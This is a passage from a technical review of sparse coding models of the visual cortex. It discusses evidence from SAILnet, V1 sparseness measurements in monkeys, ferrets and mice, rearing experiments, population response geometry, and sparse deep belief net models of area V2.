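Here yᵢ is the number of spikes neuron i fires for an image, Xₖ is the value of pixel k, and Qᵢₖ is the weight from pixel k to neuron i. Wᵢⱼ is the strength of the inhibition between neurons i and j, θᵢ is neuron i's threshold, p is the target number of spikes per image, and the η's are learning rates. The first rule is Hebbian, with an extra term that stops the weights from growing indefinitely. The second strengthens the inhibition between neurons that fire together more often than independent neurons would. The third raises the threshold of a neuron that fires too often.

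Zylberberg and colleagues prove that the first rule approximates Olshausen and Field's when activity is sparse and uncorrelated. The first rule omits terms that contain the product yᵢyⱼ for every other neuron j. If p is 0.05 and the neurons are uncorrelated, this product averages 0.0025, while yᵢ² averages at least 0.05 because spikes come in whole numbers. Each omitted term is therefore small, and the terms largely cancel if the other neurons' weights for a given pixel average about zero. Apart from any energy it saves, sparseness allows a synapse to be updated without information from most of the network.

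The network had 1,536 of these neurons, six for each pixel in the 16 by 16 patches used to train it. A patch produced only 75 spikes on average. The network learned blobs, Gabor functions and elongated edge detectors, and their values of n_x and n_y covered the same region as those of Ringach's cells. This overlap doesn't show that the values were distributed in the same way within the region. The comparison also used only the 116 of 250 macaque fields for which the fitting procedure gave a usable Gabor function.

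SAILnet also predicts that inhibition between two neurons should be stronger the more their receptive fields overlap, and that the strengths should roughly follow a lognormal distribution, in which most connections are weak and a few are very strong. Physiologists had found such a distribution for excitatory connections in rat V1, but in 2011 nobody knew whether it held for inhibitory ones. The network is a simplification of the cortex. Its neurons inhibit each other directly, whereas excitatory neurons in the cortex do so through inhibitory cells, and it alternates between periods of coding and learning.

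If a learned dictionary resembles V1's receptive fields, it should also help predict V1 neurons' responses. Wu, Rockwell and colleagues tested this in *Complexity and diversity in sparse code priors improve receptive field characterization* (2021), using recordings of 1,413 neurons from two awake macaques that viewed thousands of black-and-white bars, curves, corners and crosses. They trained a small network with 24 fixed filters as its first layer to predict each neuron's responses. Filters that a sparse coding algorithm had learned from natural scenes gave significantly better predictions than Gabor filters, especially for neurons that preferred complex patterns. This is stronger evidence for the learned dictionary than visual resemblance, but it isn't evidence for sparse inference because the network applied the filters without competition between them.

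### How sparsely V1 neurons respond

The first direct measurements of sparseness used small numbers of neurons. In *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision* (2000), Vinje and Gallant recorded from awake macaques viewing natural scenes or stimuli that simulated natural vision. They compared responses when the stimulus covered only the classical receptive field, the region that can drive the neuron by itself, with responses when it also covered the surrounding area. The larger stimulus made individual neurons more selective and the population response sparser, and it strongly reduced the correlations between pairs of neurons.

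Explaining away predicts an effect of this kind because a larger image activates more neurons, and these can account for parts of the image to which a given neuron would otherwise respond. But a circuit that divides each neuron's response by the activity of its neighbours could also make responses more selective, so the effect isn't specific to sparse coding. It may also be limited to some cell types. *Animation of natural scene by virtual eye-movements*, a study of V1 neurons in the cat, found greater sparseness in excitatory cells, but cites other researchers who found the opposite in inhibitory cells.

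Tolhurst, Smyth and Thompson recorded from 89 neurons in anaesthetised ferrets while flashing photographs of natural scenes (*The Sparseness of Neuronal Responses in Ferret Primary Visual Cortex*, 2009). The median rate was 4.1 spikes per second, slightly higher than they expected from the energy that spikes use, and the neurons differed widely in how they responded. In the abstract of an earlier talk on these experiments, Tolhurst wrote that it had been difficult to establish what a sparse code would look like (*Is the code in ferret V1 a 'sparse code'?*, 2006). The theory does not specify what fraction of neurons should be active.

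Two-photon imaging, which detects activity from the glow of a calcium-sensitive protein, later let researchers record from many neighbouring neurons at once. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer*, showed 2,250 natural images to two awake macaques. On average, an image drove about 0.5 per cent of the recorded neurons to more than half of their peak response (6.0 of 1,225 in one monkey and 4.1 of 982 in the other).

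Tang and colleagues also found that, on average, a neuron exceeded half its peak response for about 0.5 per cent of the images. This has to equal the average percentage of neurons that exceeded half their peak for each image, because the half-peak criterion counts every response as either on or off. The match is therefore not evidence that lifetime and population sparseness are related, although Tang and colleagues took it as a sign that they are.

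The half-peak criterion also gives a much lower figure than other measures might suggest. If a neuron's responses follow an exponential distribution, the Treves–Rolls measure *a* is a moderate 0.5, but the expected share of responses above half the neuron's peak is only about 0.89/√n for n images, or 1.9 per cent for 2,250 images. Showing four times as many images would halve this share, because a larger set tends to include an image that evokes a stronger peak response. The figure for the monkeys' neurons was 0.5 per cent, about a quarter of the 1.9 per cent in this example, so they were sparse by this comparison too. The other 99.5 per cent of neurons responded less strongly but were not silent.

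The weaker responses also carried information. Using all the responses, a decoder identified which of the 2,250 images a monkey had seen 54 per cent of the time in one animal and 38 per cent in the other, against 0.04 per cent by chance. Using only the strongest 0.5 per cent of responses, it was correct 28 and 21 per cent of the time. To reach 99 per cent of its full performance, it needed the strongest 40 per cent of responses in one monkey and 30 per cent in the other.

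*Natural images are reliably represented by sparse and variable populations of neurons* (Yoshida and Ohki, 2020) found that 2.5 per cent of V1 neurons in mice responded to a given natural image, although 85 per cent were responsive to the set of 200 images. The animals in the main experiment were anaesthetised. Of the same neurons, 12.5 per cent responded to any one direction of a moving grating, so poor recordings do not explain the low figure for natural images. Yoshida and Ohki could reconstruct the rough structure of an image from its few highly responsive neurons, and including the others made the reconstruction slightly worse. This seems to conflict with the macaque result, but the tasks were different, and weakly responsive neurons also add noise to a linear reconstruction.

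Yoshida and Ohki's data also show the response curve that Olshausen had proposed looking for. The researchers predicted each neuron's responses from a weighted sum of Gabor filters, then fitted a curve to correct the predictions. The correction reduced weak responses and increased strong ones, as Olshausen expected. However, the correction is a fixed nonlinearity at the neuron's output, which Olshausen had warned could also explain the curve, so the result does not show that competition between neurons causes it.

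Recent evidence is more mixed than the lowest percentages suggest. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (2025) reports a continuous range of lifetime sparseness in mouse V1, with no separate groups of sparse and non-sparse neurons. A later version of the paper describes visual cortical neurons as "distributed rather than strongly sparse", partly because complex cells respond to a large fraction of natural images. The disagreement with Tang and colleagues is partly about which responses count as strong.

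### Development and anaesthesia

Even without a target value for sparseness, experiments can test whether it changes in the direction the theory predicts. *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex* (Berkes, White and Fiser, 2009) examined two such predictions. If the cortex learns to be sparse, its responses should become sparser as an animal gains visual experience. If competition between neurons produces the sparseness, disrupting that competition should make the responses less sparse.

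They first checked these expectations in a sparse coding model with 48 units, trained on natural image patches reduced to 36 dimensions. They used three measures that are high when responses are sparse. Two are reversed versions of the Treves–Rolls measure, one for lifetime sparseness and one for population sparseness. The third, activity sparseness, is the share of neurons responding below a threshold. All three rose during learning.

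Sparseness in ferret V1 fell with age. Berkes and colleagues recorded from 15 ferrets between the opening of the eyes, at about 29 days, and adulthood, at up to 151 days. Each ferret watched scenes from a film for a total of 25 minutes while 16 electrodes recorded activity in V1. The rank correlation with age was −0.65 for lifetime sparseness, −0.75 for population sparseness and −0.79 for activity sparseness. The neurons also became less independent, as the difference between their joint activity and what independent neurons would produce increased with age (correlation 0.73).

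The prediction for anaesthesia comes from explaining away, which depends on connections between units. When Berkes and colleagues weakened these connections in their model, all three measures of sparseness fell. They argued that the anaesthetic isoflurane should have a similar effect, because earlier studies indicated that low doses disrupt signals within the cortex while leaving its visual input mostly intact.

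Berkes and colleagues recorded 39 units in three rats, awake and at four levels of anaesthesia, during a two-minute film of a walk in the woods. All three measures of sparseness rose with the dose of anaesthetic. A flickering light still produced a clear signal in V1, and the signal-to-noise ratio did not fall significantly, so the anaesthetic had not simply cut off the visual input. They concluded that earlier reports of high sparseness most likely reflected the selectivity of the neurons or the effects of anaesthesia rather than active optimisation.

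The anaesthesia result is hard to interpret because isoflurane also lowers firing rates and suppresses background activity, and lower background activity alone makes a neuron look sparser on the Treves–Rolls measure. Activity sparseness, which Berkes and colleagues describe as unaffected by such shifts, also rose, but the sample was only three rats. *Latency shortening with enhanced sparseness and responsiveness in V1* (2022) compared different states and found a result more favourable to sparse coding. Neurons in the upper layers of V1 responded to fewer stimuli when the animal explored a scene with its own eye movements than when images appeared in front of it.

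In *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013) answered the ferret result by arguing that whether sparseness rises or falls depends on where learning starts. A model's parameters determine the sparseness it reaches, but it can start above or below that level. They trained a 250-neuron SAILnet twice on natural images. All three measures of sparseness fell during learning when the network began with high thresholds and strong inhibition, and rose when it began with lower thresholds and weaker inhibition. The two networks ended with similar sparseness and receptive fields.

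They got the same two outcomes from Olshausen and Field's program by changing only the size of the random initial basis functions. Large initial functions made sparseness rise during learning, and small ones made it fall. Reconstructing an image from small functions takes large coefficients. The penalty on these is heavy, so units that improve the reconstruction only a little switch off. As the functions grow, the coefficients shrink and activity spreads across more units.

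Zylberberg and DeWeese also checked that the network whose sparseness fell had learned realistic receptive fields. For each of Ringach's 250 macaque fields, they found the best match among the model's fields, allowing any shift, rotation or change of size. As a benchmark, they found the best match among the other 249 macaque fields. The macaque fields matched each other slightly better than the model's fields matched them, a statistically significant difference. The quality of the model's matches did not differ significantly depending on whether its sparseness had risen or fallen.

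The reply shows that falling sparseness does not rule out sparse coding, but not that activity in young ferrets starts out sparser for the same reason as in the model. That would require evidence about thresholds and inhibition in the developing cortex. The reply also weakens the change in sparseness as a test of the theory, since a rise would not have supported it either. The growing dependence between neurons remains unexplained. SAILnet learns to reduce correlations, and Zylberberg and DeWeese acknowledge that the ferret data show the opposite trend. They add that differences between awake and anaesthetised animals may be a further problem for sparse coding, and that it is unclear how the theory could account for many properties of complex cells.

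### Animals with abnormal visual experience

Changing what a young animal sees tests the theory more directly than observing normal development. If V1 adapts to the statistics of its input, a model trained on altered images should develop the same abnormalities as an animal raised with similarly altered vision. Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill (2013), in *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes*, compared models with published experiments on cats under six conditions. These included covering one eye, covering each eye in turn, showing the animals mostly stripes of one orientation, and misaligning the eyes. The researchers filtered pairs of photographs to imitate each condition and trained three algorithms on the results: independent component analysis, k-means clustering (which groups similar patches together) and a product of experts (a probabilistic model).

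All three models reproduced the main changes in every condition. When the covered eye alternated, 89 per cent of the units in the product of experts responded to only one eye, compared with 17 per cent after normal training. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found 91 per cent in cats. When one eye saw horizontal stripes and the other saw vertical ones, the model's share of units that responded to only one eye rose to 31 per cent, a smaller change than in the animals. For the two striped conditions, Hunt and colleagues had to include 10 per cent normal images to keep the receptive fields from losing their structure. They suggest that these images might stand in for the structure that exists in the cortex before the eyes open.

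These results support the idea that early experience shapes receptive fields according to the statistics of the input. They are weaker evidence for Olshausen and Field's particular cost function, because three quite different algorithms succeeded. The algorithms clearly differed only when the models received normal input to both eyes for a small part of their training. In that condition, independent component analysis recovered fewer responses to the deprived eye than the other two did. Hunt and colleagues suspect this was because it had fewer units to allocate.

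They also proposed an experiment to test the role of sparseness. Animals would grow up seeing mainly noise in which most pixels are close to grey and a few are very bright or very dark. The models predict that this would produce tiny receptive fields without orientation, even if half of the input is natural scenes. Noise with a Gaussian or uniform distribution should have much less influence. Correlations between pixels could not easily explain such a difference, because none of these types of noise has any.

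### The geometry of population responses

Large recordings also allow researchers to study how the whole population varies, without choosing a threshold for when a neuron is active. *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (Stringer et al., 2019) analysed the responses of about 10,000 neurons in V1 of awake mice to 2,800 natural images. It used a form of principal component analysis that relies on showing each image twice. Random fluctuations differ between showings, so only the variation that the images cause contributes to the variance shared between them.

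Stringer and colleagues found that the variance of the nth component was proportional to 1/n, so the tenth component had a tenth of the variance of the first. If this slow decline continued over 2,800 components, the first ten would hold 34 per cent of the variance, and those after the hundredth would hold 39 per cent. The pattern persisted when the researchers whitened the images, so it did not come simply from the frequency content of natural scenes. They also proved that a slower decline would prevent the code from being smooth, meaning that tiny changes in an image could dominate the response. They argue that V1's code uses about as many dimensions as it can while remaining smooth.

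This interpretation is now in dispute. *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information* (Tatsukawa and Teramae, 2025) proves that population codes are much less fragile in the unsmooth range than researchers had believed, and derives the same power law from a trade-off between energy use and information. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (Pospisil and Pillow, 2025) questions the measurement itself, because estimating so many components is difficult when there are more neurons than trials. Using new statistical tools, Pospisil and Pillow found that two exponents fit the mouse data better than one, and that the later components decline faster than 1/n. If so, the population response has substantially fewer dimensions than Stringer and colleagues had inferred.

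The evidence from other species is less detailed. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* also reports an exponent close to one in macaque recordings, but from only 166 neurons, which it describes as too few to confirm the pattern.

Neither a 1/n spectrum nor a steeper one shows whether the code is sparse, because mixing the neurons' responses by a rotation can change sparseness completely while leaving the variances of the principal components the same. This invented example shows two populations of four neurons responding to the same four images.

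| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Lifetime *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse population, neuron 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Sparse population, neuron 2 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Sparse population, neuron 3 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Sparse population, neuron 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0.25 |
| Dense population, neuron 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 1.00 |
| Dense population, neuron 2 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0.50 |
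| Dense population, neuron 3 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Dense population, neuron 4 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0.50 |

Both populations have three components with a variance of 16 and a fourth with none, so their spectra are identical.

The spectrum does help test Barlow's original idea of removing redundancy. If the neurons were uncorrelated and varied by the same amount, every component would have the same variance and the spectrum would be flat. A 1/n decline is far from flat, and Pospisil and Pillow found an even steeper one. V1 therefore keeps a good deal of redundancy, which is consistent with the growing dependence between neurons that Berkes and colleagues saw in ferrets.

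Pospisil and Pillow also found that models of V1 predict the leading components more than 25 per cent better than they predict single neurons. Sparse coding theory might suggest the reverse, since each neuron in it carries one coefficient. Part of the advantage could come from averaging, because a component combines many neurons and some of their noise cancels. Even so, the result gives no reason to prefer the single neuron as the unit of description.

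### What a match of shapes can show

The 1996 model's most successful prediction is still the shape of receptive fields, but many other methods predict the same shape. Independent component analysis, clustering and the product of experts all learn Gabor-like filters from natural images. So do networks trained to classify labelled photographs. AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton published in 2012, has many such filters in its first layer, although its training did not penalise dense activity.

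Bornschein and colleagues changed a more basic assumption by letting components hide one another instead of adding up. The component with the largest absolute value at a pixel sets that pixel's value. If two components have the values 0.6 and −0.8 there, a linear model adds them to get −0.2, while the occlusion model gives −0.8. They compared the two models, which were otherwise identical, and both learned many Gabor-like fields.

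The occlusion model learned a much higher percentage of globular fields than the other model in every version of the experiment, and it came closer to the high percentages measured in animals. Bornschein and colleagues suggest that these fields may be evidence that V1 encodes occlusions. But Rehn and Sommer's network and SAILnet also learn globular fields, even though both add their components together. At least two different changes to the 1996 model therefore correct the same mismatch with the recordings. The way researchers filter the images before training also affects the shapes of the fields, so small differences in the percentage of globular fields are weak evidence for any one model.

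The similarity in shape between the model's filters and V1's receptive fields is evidence against theories in which V1 responds only to correlations between pairs of pixels. Principal component analysis uses only those correlations, and it does not produce localised, oriented filters from natural images. The similarity also supports the view that V1's receptive fields suit the structure of natural scenes, as do the rearing experiments. It cannot show that the cortex minimises activity, because many other methods produce the same shapes.

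The theories differ more in their predictions about how neurons interact. In independent component analysis, each unit applies a fixed filter, so silencing one unit leaves the others unchanged. In sparse coding, silencing an active neuron should increase the responses of neurons with overlapping receptive fields, because they take over representing its part of the image. This experiment would test explaining away directly, which comparing receptive field shapes cannot do, but it would not distinguish sparse coding from every model with inhibition between similar neurons.

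## The sparse deep belief net model of area V2

If V1 encodes images sparsely, the next area, V2, might encode V1's output sparsely too. A model could then predict the receptive fields of V2 neurons by learning one sparse code on top of another. In *Sparse deep belief net model for visual area V2* (2007), Lee, Ekanadham and Ng tried this with a two-layer neural network and compared the result with recordings from monkeys. Several groups had compared learned filters with V1, but Lee and colleagues knew of no serious quantitative comparison between a deep learning algorithm and a later visual area.

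Modelers of V2 had little data to work with. Boynton and Hegdé (2004), in *Visual Cortex*, point out that V2 is as large as V1 in the macaque, yet by their rough count, recording studies of V1 outnumbered those of V2 by ten to one. Nobody had found a stimulus that excited V2 cells in a way that made the cells' purpose obvious.

### Restricted Boltzmann machines

Lee and colleagues built their model from restricted Boltzmann machines. Each of these has a layer of visible units vᵢ, which hold the data (here the pixels of an image patch), and a layer of hidden units hⱼ, which are either on (1) or off (0). A weight wᵢⱼ links each visible unit to each hidden unit and works in both directions. The machine is "restricted" because units in the same layer have no connections to each other. Every combination of visible and hidden values has an energy:

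E(v, h) = (1/2σ²) Σᵢ vᵢ² − (1/σ²) [Σᵢ cᵢvᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼhⱼ + Σᵢⱼ vᵢwᵢⱼhⱼ]

The probability of a combination is proportional to exp(−E), so low energy means high probability. The bias cᵢ sets how bright pixel i tends to be, bⱼ sets how active hidden unit j tends to be, and σ is the amount of noise in the pixels. The last term lowers the energy when a hidden unit is on and the patch matches its weights.

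Turning on hidden unit j changes the energy by −(bⱼ + Σᵢ wᵢⱼvᵢ)/σ². No other hidden unit appears in this expression, so for a given patch the hidden units are independent of each other:

P(hⱼ = 1 | v) = logistic[(bⱼ + Σᵢ wᵢⱼvᵢ)/σ²], where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Given the hidden units, each pixel has a Gaussian distribution with mean cᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼhⱼ and variance σ². The mean is a weighted sum like the one in Olshausen and Field's image model, with the hidden units as coefficients and their weights as dictionary elements.

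The hidden units take only one pass to compute, but they do not explain each other away. In the earlier two-pixel example, if three hidden units have weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), a bias of −0.5 each and σ = 0.4, the image (0.71, 0.71) turns them on with probabilities 0.79, 0.79 and 0.96. All three will usually be on, although the third alone accounts for the image. The average reconstruction is then about 1.5 at each pixel, twice what it should be. Training has to find weights and biases that avoid such errors, because the units cannot correct them while responding.

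The competition disappears because of the prior. Summing over all possible images gives the probability of a hidden pattern before one sees any image:

P(h) ∝ exp{[Σⱼ bⱼhⱼ + ½ Σᵢ (cᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼhⱼ)²] / σ²}

Multiplying out the square produces a term for each pair of active units, equal to the overlap between their weights. The prior therefore makes units with overlapping weights more likely to be active together. Reconstructing the image makes these units compete, as in Olshausen and Field's model, but the pair terms cancel that competition exactly.

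### One step of contrastive divergence

Training aims to make the observed patches probable. The ideal change to a weight depends on the difference between two averages of vᵢhⱼ, one over real patches and one over patches the machine would generate. The second average is intractable because 400 hidden units have 2⁴⁰⁰ possible patterns.

Contrastive divergence, an approximation by Geoffrey Hinton, replaces it with the result of a single step. The algorithm computes the hidden units' probabilities from a real patch and turns each unit on or off at random with those probabilities. It then generates a reconstruction of the patch from the hidden units, and computes the hidden units again from the reconstruction. Each weight changes by

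Δwᵢⱼ = α (⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩data − ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩recon)

where α is the learning rate. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.8 and a hidden unit's activation is 0.9, and after reconstruction these fall to 0.5 and 0.7. The products are 0.72 and 0.35, so the weight between them grows by 0.37α. The weights stop changing on average when the reconstructions have the same correlations between pixels and hidden units as the real patches. The biases follow the same rule, with vᵢ or hⱼ alone in place of the product.

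### The penalty on average activation

Restricted Boltzmann machines tend to learn dense codes. Lee and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the training objective:

λ Σⱼ [p − (1/m) Σₗ E(hⱼ | v⁽ˡ⁾)]²

Here v⁽ˡ⁾ is the lth of m patches, and E(hⱼ | v⁽ˡ⁾) is the probability that unit j turns on for that patch. The penalty is zero when a unit's average activation equals the target p, and grows when the unit is on too often or too rarely. The model uses p = 0.02 in the first layer and p = 0.05 in the second, with λ = 1/p.

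After each contrastive divergence step, the algorithm takes one gradient descent step on this penalty. Each batch contains 200 patches, and a first-layer unit at its target activity turns on for about four of them. Because the gradient computed from a batch is a biased estimate, Lee and colleagues applied this step only to the biases bⱼ. The penalty therefore raises a unit's threshold if it is too active and lowers it if it is not active enough. SAILnet later used a similar rule for its thresholds, but its neurons also learn to inhibit each other, which the hidden units here cannot do.

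The penalty averages each unit's activation probability over patches, so it controls lifetime sparseness, but only through the mean. A unit with a probability of 0.02 for every patch would meet the target and carry no information, so any selectivity has to come from fitting the data. The penalty also doesn't limit how many units a single patch activates. If all 400 first-layer units meet the target, an average of eight are active per patch, but the penalty is the same if half the patches activate 16 units and the other half activate none.

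### Two layers trained on natural images

A deep belief net is a stack of restricted Boltzmann machines, which Hinton and colleagues had proposed training greedily, one layer at a time. Once the first machine has learned, the algorithm freezes its weights and uses its hidden activations as the data for the second. In some cases this procedure provably optimises a lower bound on the probability of the data, but the proof requires each layer to have at least as many units as the one below. Lee and colleagues put a layer of 200 units on top of one with 400, which violates this condition, but they note that stacking works in practice without it.

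The first layer learned oriented, Gabor-like edges from 100,000 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, taken from 2,000 natural images. When trained on handwritten digits, the same algorithm learned pen strokes instead, so it has no built-in preference for edges.

Most of the second-layer weights ended up close to zero, and a few were strongly positive or negative, so each unit combined a small number of edge detectors. Some units joined edges along one line into a contour, and others joined edges that meet at a corner or junction. Lee and colleagues visualized each second-layer unit by adding up its first-layer elements in proportion to their weights. This picture shows which edges a unit combines, but it leaves out the logistic function between the layers, so they had to test the units with stimuli, as a physiologist would, to find out what they respond to.

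### The comparison with Ito and Komatsu's neurons

The main data came from Ito and Komatsu (2004), in *Representation of Angles Embedded within Contour Stimuli in Area V2*. They recorded from 114 neurons in the superficial layer of V2 while two macaques kept their eyes on a fixed point. Each stimulus was two lines running outwards from the centre of the neuron's receptive field, each in one of 12 directions, giving 66 different pairs. Ninety-one of the neurons responded selectively to these stimuli. For 41 of them, the selective responses were to angles between 60 and 150 degrees and were distinct from the responses to straight lines and sharp angles.

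These responses are easier to compare on a grid where each row stands for the direction of one line and each column for the direction of the other. A neuron that responds to a line in one particular direction, regardless of the other line's direction, produces a stripe along a row or column. A neuron that needs a specific pair produces a small spot, as 29 of the neurons did. A neuron whose response depended only on the width of the angle would produce a diagonal stripe, as would one whose response depended only on the direction in which the angle pointed, but Ito and Komatsu found no neurons of either kind.

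Lee and colleagues showed the same angles to their network. They moved each stimulus across the patch to find where a unit responded most strongly, and measured its responses there. They also rescaled the contrast of the stimuli, because the network had learned from images with a very different range of contrast.

As in the monkey study, they left out units that did not respond strongly to corners and edges. To find these units, they enlarged random images of 2 by 2 to 4 by 4 pixels into blurry patterns the size of a patch. They set the contrast so that about 5 per cent of the second-layer units responded maximally to the blurry patterns, and excluded those units. They chose the 5 per cent figure themselves, but if it removed only about ten of 200 units, it cannot have changed the results much.

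Lee and colleagues compared five distributions from the model with the monkey data. The first was of the angle that evoked each unit's strongest response. The other four were of the number of stimuli along a row, a column and each diagonal of the grid that evoked more than 80 per cent of that response. They judged that the model matched the recordings "fairly well" on many of these measures.

The row and column counts are a weak test. Boynton and Hegdé built a model V2 neuron by adding the responses of two V1 simple cells, and it produced the same stripes as one of the recorded neurons. Any network whose second layer combines a few edge detectors should produce similar stripes. A sum does not explain the neurons that respond to a pair of lines but only weakly to either line alone. Their responses require some nonlinear interaction.

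The distribution of preferred angles is more informative because it depends on which edges a unit has learned to combine. In the sparse network, 17 per cent of the second-layer units responded most strongly to an angle between 60 and 120 degrees, compared with 22 per cent of the monkeys' neurons and 2 per cent of the units in a network trained without the penalty. An even spread from 0 to 180 degrees would put 33 per cent in that range, so angles near 90 degrees are somewhat under-represented in V2 and in the sparse network, and almost absent in the network without the penalty.

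The ordinary network used as a control also learned oriented edges in its first layer, though this took careful settings and long training. First-layer edges are therefore not enough to produce corners in the second layer. But neither layer of the control network had the sparseness penalty, so the comparison does not show in which layer sparseness mattered.

The match also does not mean that either the model's units or the monkeys' neurons are corner detectors. Ito and Komatsu thought their angle-selective neurons were "unlikely to be specific angle detectors", because the best single lines evoked responses as strong as the best angle did.

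Lee and colleagues also made a less detailed comparison with recordings by Jay Hegdé and David Van Essen, using bars, angles, arcs, circles and three-armed stars. Many second-layer units responded mainly to one of these classes. More of them preferred acute angles than obtuse ones, and far fewer preferred the stars, which is consistent with the recordings.

They cautioned that the result "by no means indicates that the cortex is a sparse RBM" (restricted Boltzmann machine). They thought it more likely reflected the importance of contours, corners and junctions in the statistics of natural images. If so, quite different algorithms should find the same shapes.

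### A replication with clustering

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2014) supplied such an algorithm in *Modeling response properties of V2 neurons using a hierarchical K-means model*. K-means clustering assigns each patch to the nearest of K centroids, moves each centroid to the average of its patches, and repeats. Treated as a network, it has one unit per centroid, and exactly one unit is active for each patch. Hu and colleagues instead assigned each patch to its L nearest centroids, so that L units are active. They stacked two layers of 200 units, with three units active in the first layer and ten in the second.

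The first layer learned edges and the second learned corners and junctions. The results on the five angle statistics were similar to those of the sparse deep belief net and of the monkeys' neurons. On the same computer, training the two layers took less than two minutes in total, compared with about 87 minutes for the deep belief net, although the two algorithms had no common stopping rule.

The two models have little in common beyond being sparse and having two layers. Lee and colleagues fixed how often each unit is active across patches, while Hu and colleagues fixed how many units are active for each patch, which is population sparseness. Units in the deep belief net do not compete when they respond, while in the clustering model only the closest centroids turn on. Each centroid is matched to the whole patch by itself, so the centroids do not add up to a reconstruction. The angle statistics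 do not distinguish between these mechanisms, which supports Lee and colleagues' suspicion that the statistics come mostly from the images.

Hu and colleagues also retrained the deep belief net to find out what its success depended on. It needed a nonlinearity between the layers, because two linear layers are equivalent to one, and a linear model can at best reproduce V1 simple cells. It also needed a second layer that was not too sparse. With p = 0.02 in both layers, the second-layer units looked like the edges of the first, but raising p to 0.04 in the second layer produced corners. Lee and colleagues had reported that their results hardly depended on σ or λ, but made no such claim about p. The match with V2 therefore depends partly on the value of p, which neither the theory nor the recordings determine.

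### Other two-stage models of V2

A different two-stage model showed the opposite effect of sparseness. In *Inference via Sparse Coding in a Hierarchical Vision Model* (2021), Bowren, Sanchez-Giraldo and Schwartz started from a V2 model by Haruo Hosoya and Aapo Hyvärinen. In its fixed early stages, Gabor filters represent simple cells, and pairs of these filters feed model complex cells, which respond equally to light and dark stripes. Principal component analysis then reduces the output to 100 numbers. For the last stage, Bowren and colleagues replaced independent component analysis with sparse coding, using a dictionary of 800 elements and an explicit search for the coefficients.

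Curves and corners appeared in their dictionary when they made the code *more* sparse. This may not contradict Hu and colleagues, because the two sparseness settings are not on a common scale. A heavy penalty in sparse coding leaves only a few elements to reconstruct the image, so each must account for more of it. In the deep belief net, p only sets how often a unit turns on. Still, no simple rule about the degree of sparseness predicts when a second layer will learn corners.

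Bowren and colleagues also tested their model on textures, which may be a better test of V2 than angles. According to *Deep Learning Predicts Correlation between a Functional Signature of Higher Visual Areas*, V2 responds to many artificial stimuli much as V1 does. But V2 neurons, unlike V1 neurons, respond more strongly to textures with the complex statistics of natural images than to noise with the same spatial frequencies. Sparse coding came closer than independent component analysis to the texture sensitivity of V2, but only when the code was very sparse. It was also better at filling in deleted parts of an image. Independent component analysis did better on all three classification tasks, including judging the angle between two lines.

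Other models learned different shapes from the same kind of input. Hyvärinen, Gutmann and Hoyer (2005), in *Statistical model of natural stimuli predicts edge-like pooling of spatial frequency channels*, applied independent component analysis to the outputs of model complex cells tuned to several ranges of stripe spacing. The second stage learned edges again, quite unlike corners, but each unit combined fine and coarse detail at the same place. The model therefore predicts V2 neurons that are at least as selective for orientation and position as their inputs, but less selective for stripe spacing. The features that a second sparse stage learns thus depend heavily on which V1 outputs the modeller feeds into it.

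The model in Shan and Cottrell's *Efficient Visual Coding* (2013) has two stages, each of which compresses the data and then expands it with sparse coding. The second stage covers a larger area of the image. Shan and Cottrell compared the model with a different set of recordings, published by Akiyuki Anzai, Xinmiao Peng and Van Essen in 2007, which mapped orientation preferences at many points within the receptive fields of V2 neurons. About 70 per cent of the 118 reported neurons preferred the same orientation everywhere, while the rest preferred different orientations in different places. Shan and Cottrell found both kinds of unit in their model, in roughly these proportions.

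About 24 per cent of the units in Shan and Cottrell's model had a preferred location but no preferred orientation. The physiologists had recorded 136 neurons and discarded 18 because they showed no orientation preference. Shan and Cottrell suggest that these neurons resemble the model's unoriented units and help to represent the outlines of objects. This prediction is testable, and it shows a risk in Lee and colleagues' rule of excluding units that respond poorly to edges and corners. The rule makes a model look more like the published neurons, but those neurons may themselves be a selected group.

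A more direct approach is to fit a two-layer model to V2 recordings instead of images. Oleskiw, Lieber and colleagues did this for neurons in two macaques, using stimuli made of superimposed grating patches. They restricted each model neuron to a sparse combination of V1-like inputs and found that the fitted neurons were well matched to natural images. Sparseness here refers to the number of connections rather than active neurons, so the study does not test whether V2 activity is sparse.

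Bowren and colleagues write that there is no consensus on which model best explains V2. *Primate V2 Receptive Fields Derived from Anatomically Identified Large-Scale V1 Inputs* adds that computational models have relied on receptive fields measured in isolation, without knowing which V1 neurons connect to which V2 neurons.

### The convolutional version

The original model has to learn a separate detector for the same edge at each position, which is impractical for large images. Lee, Grosse and colleagues (2009), in *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks for Scalable Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations*, solved this by applying each filter at every position in the image. The version they trained on natural scenes had 24 filters in the first layer and 100 in the second. The first layer again learned oriented edges, but only with the penalty on average activation. Many second-layer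 units responded selectively to contours, corners, angles and surface boundaries, though this time the comparison with V2 was only qualitative.

Between the layers, the network groups each filter's units into blocks of 2 by 2 neighbouring positions. At most one unit in a block can be on, and the next layer receives only whether any unit in the block is on. This shrinks the representation and makes it less sensitive to small shifts. The one-unit limit also makes positions within a block compete, but only for the same filter, so two different filters that match the same edge can still both respond.

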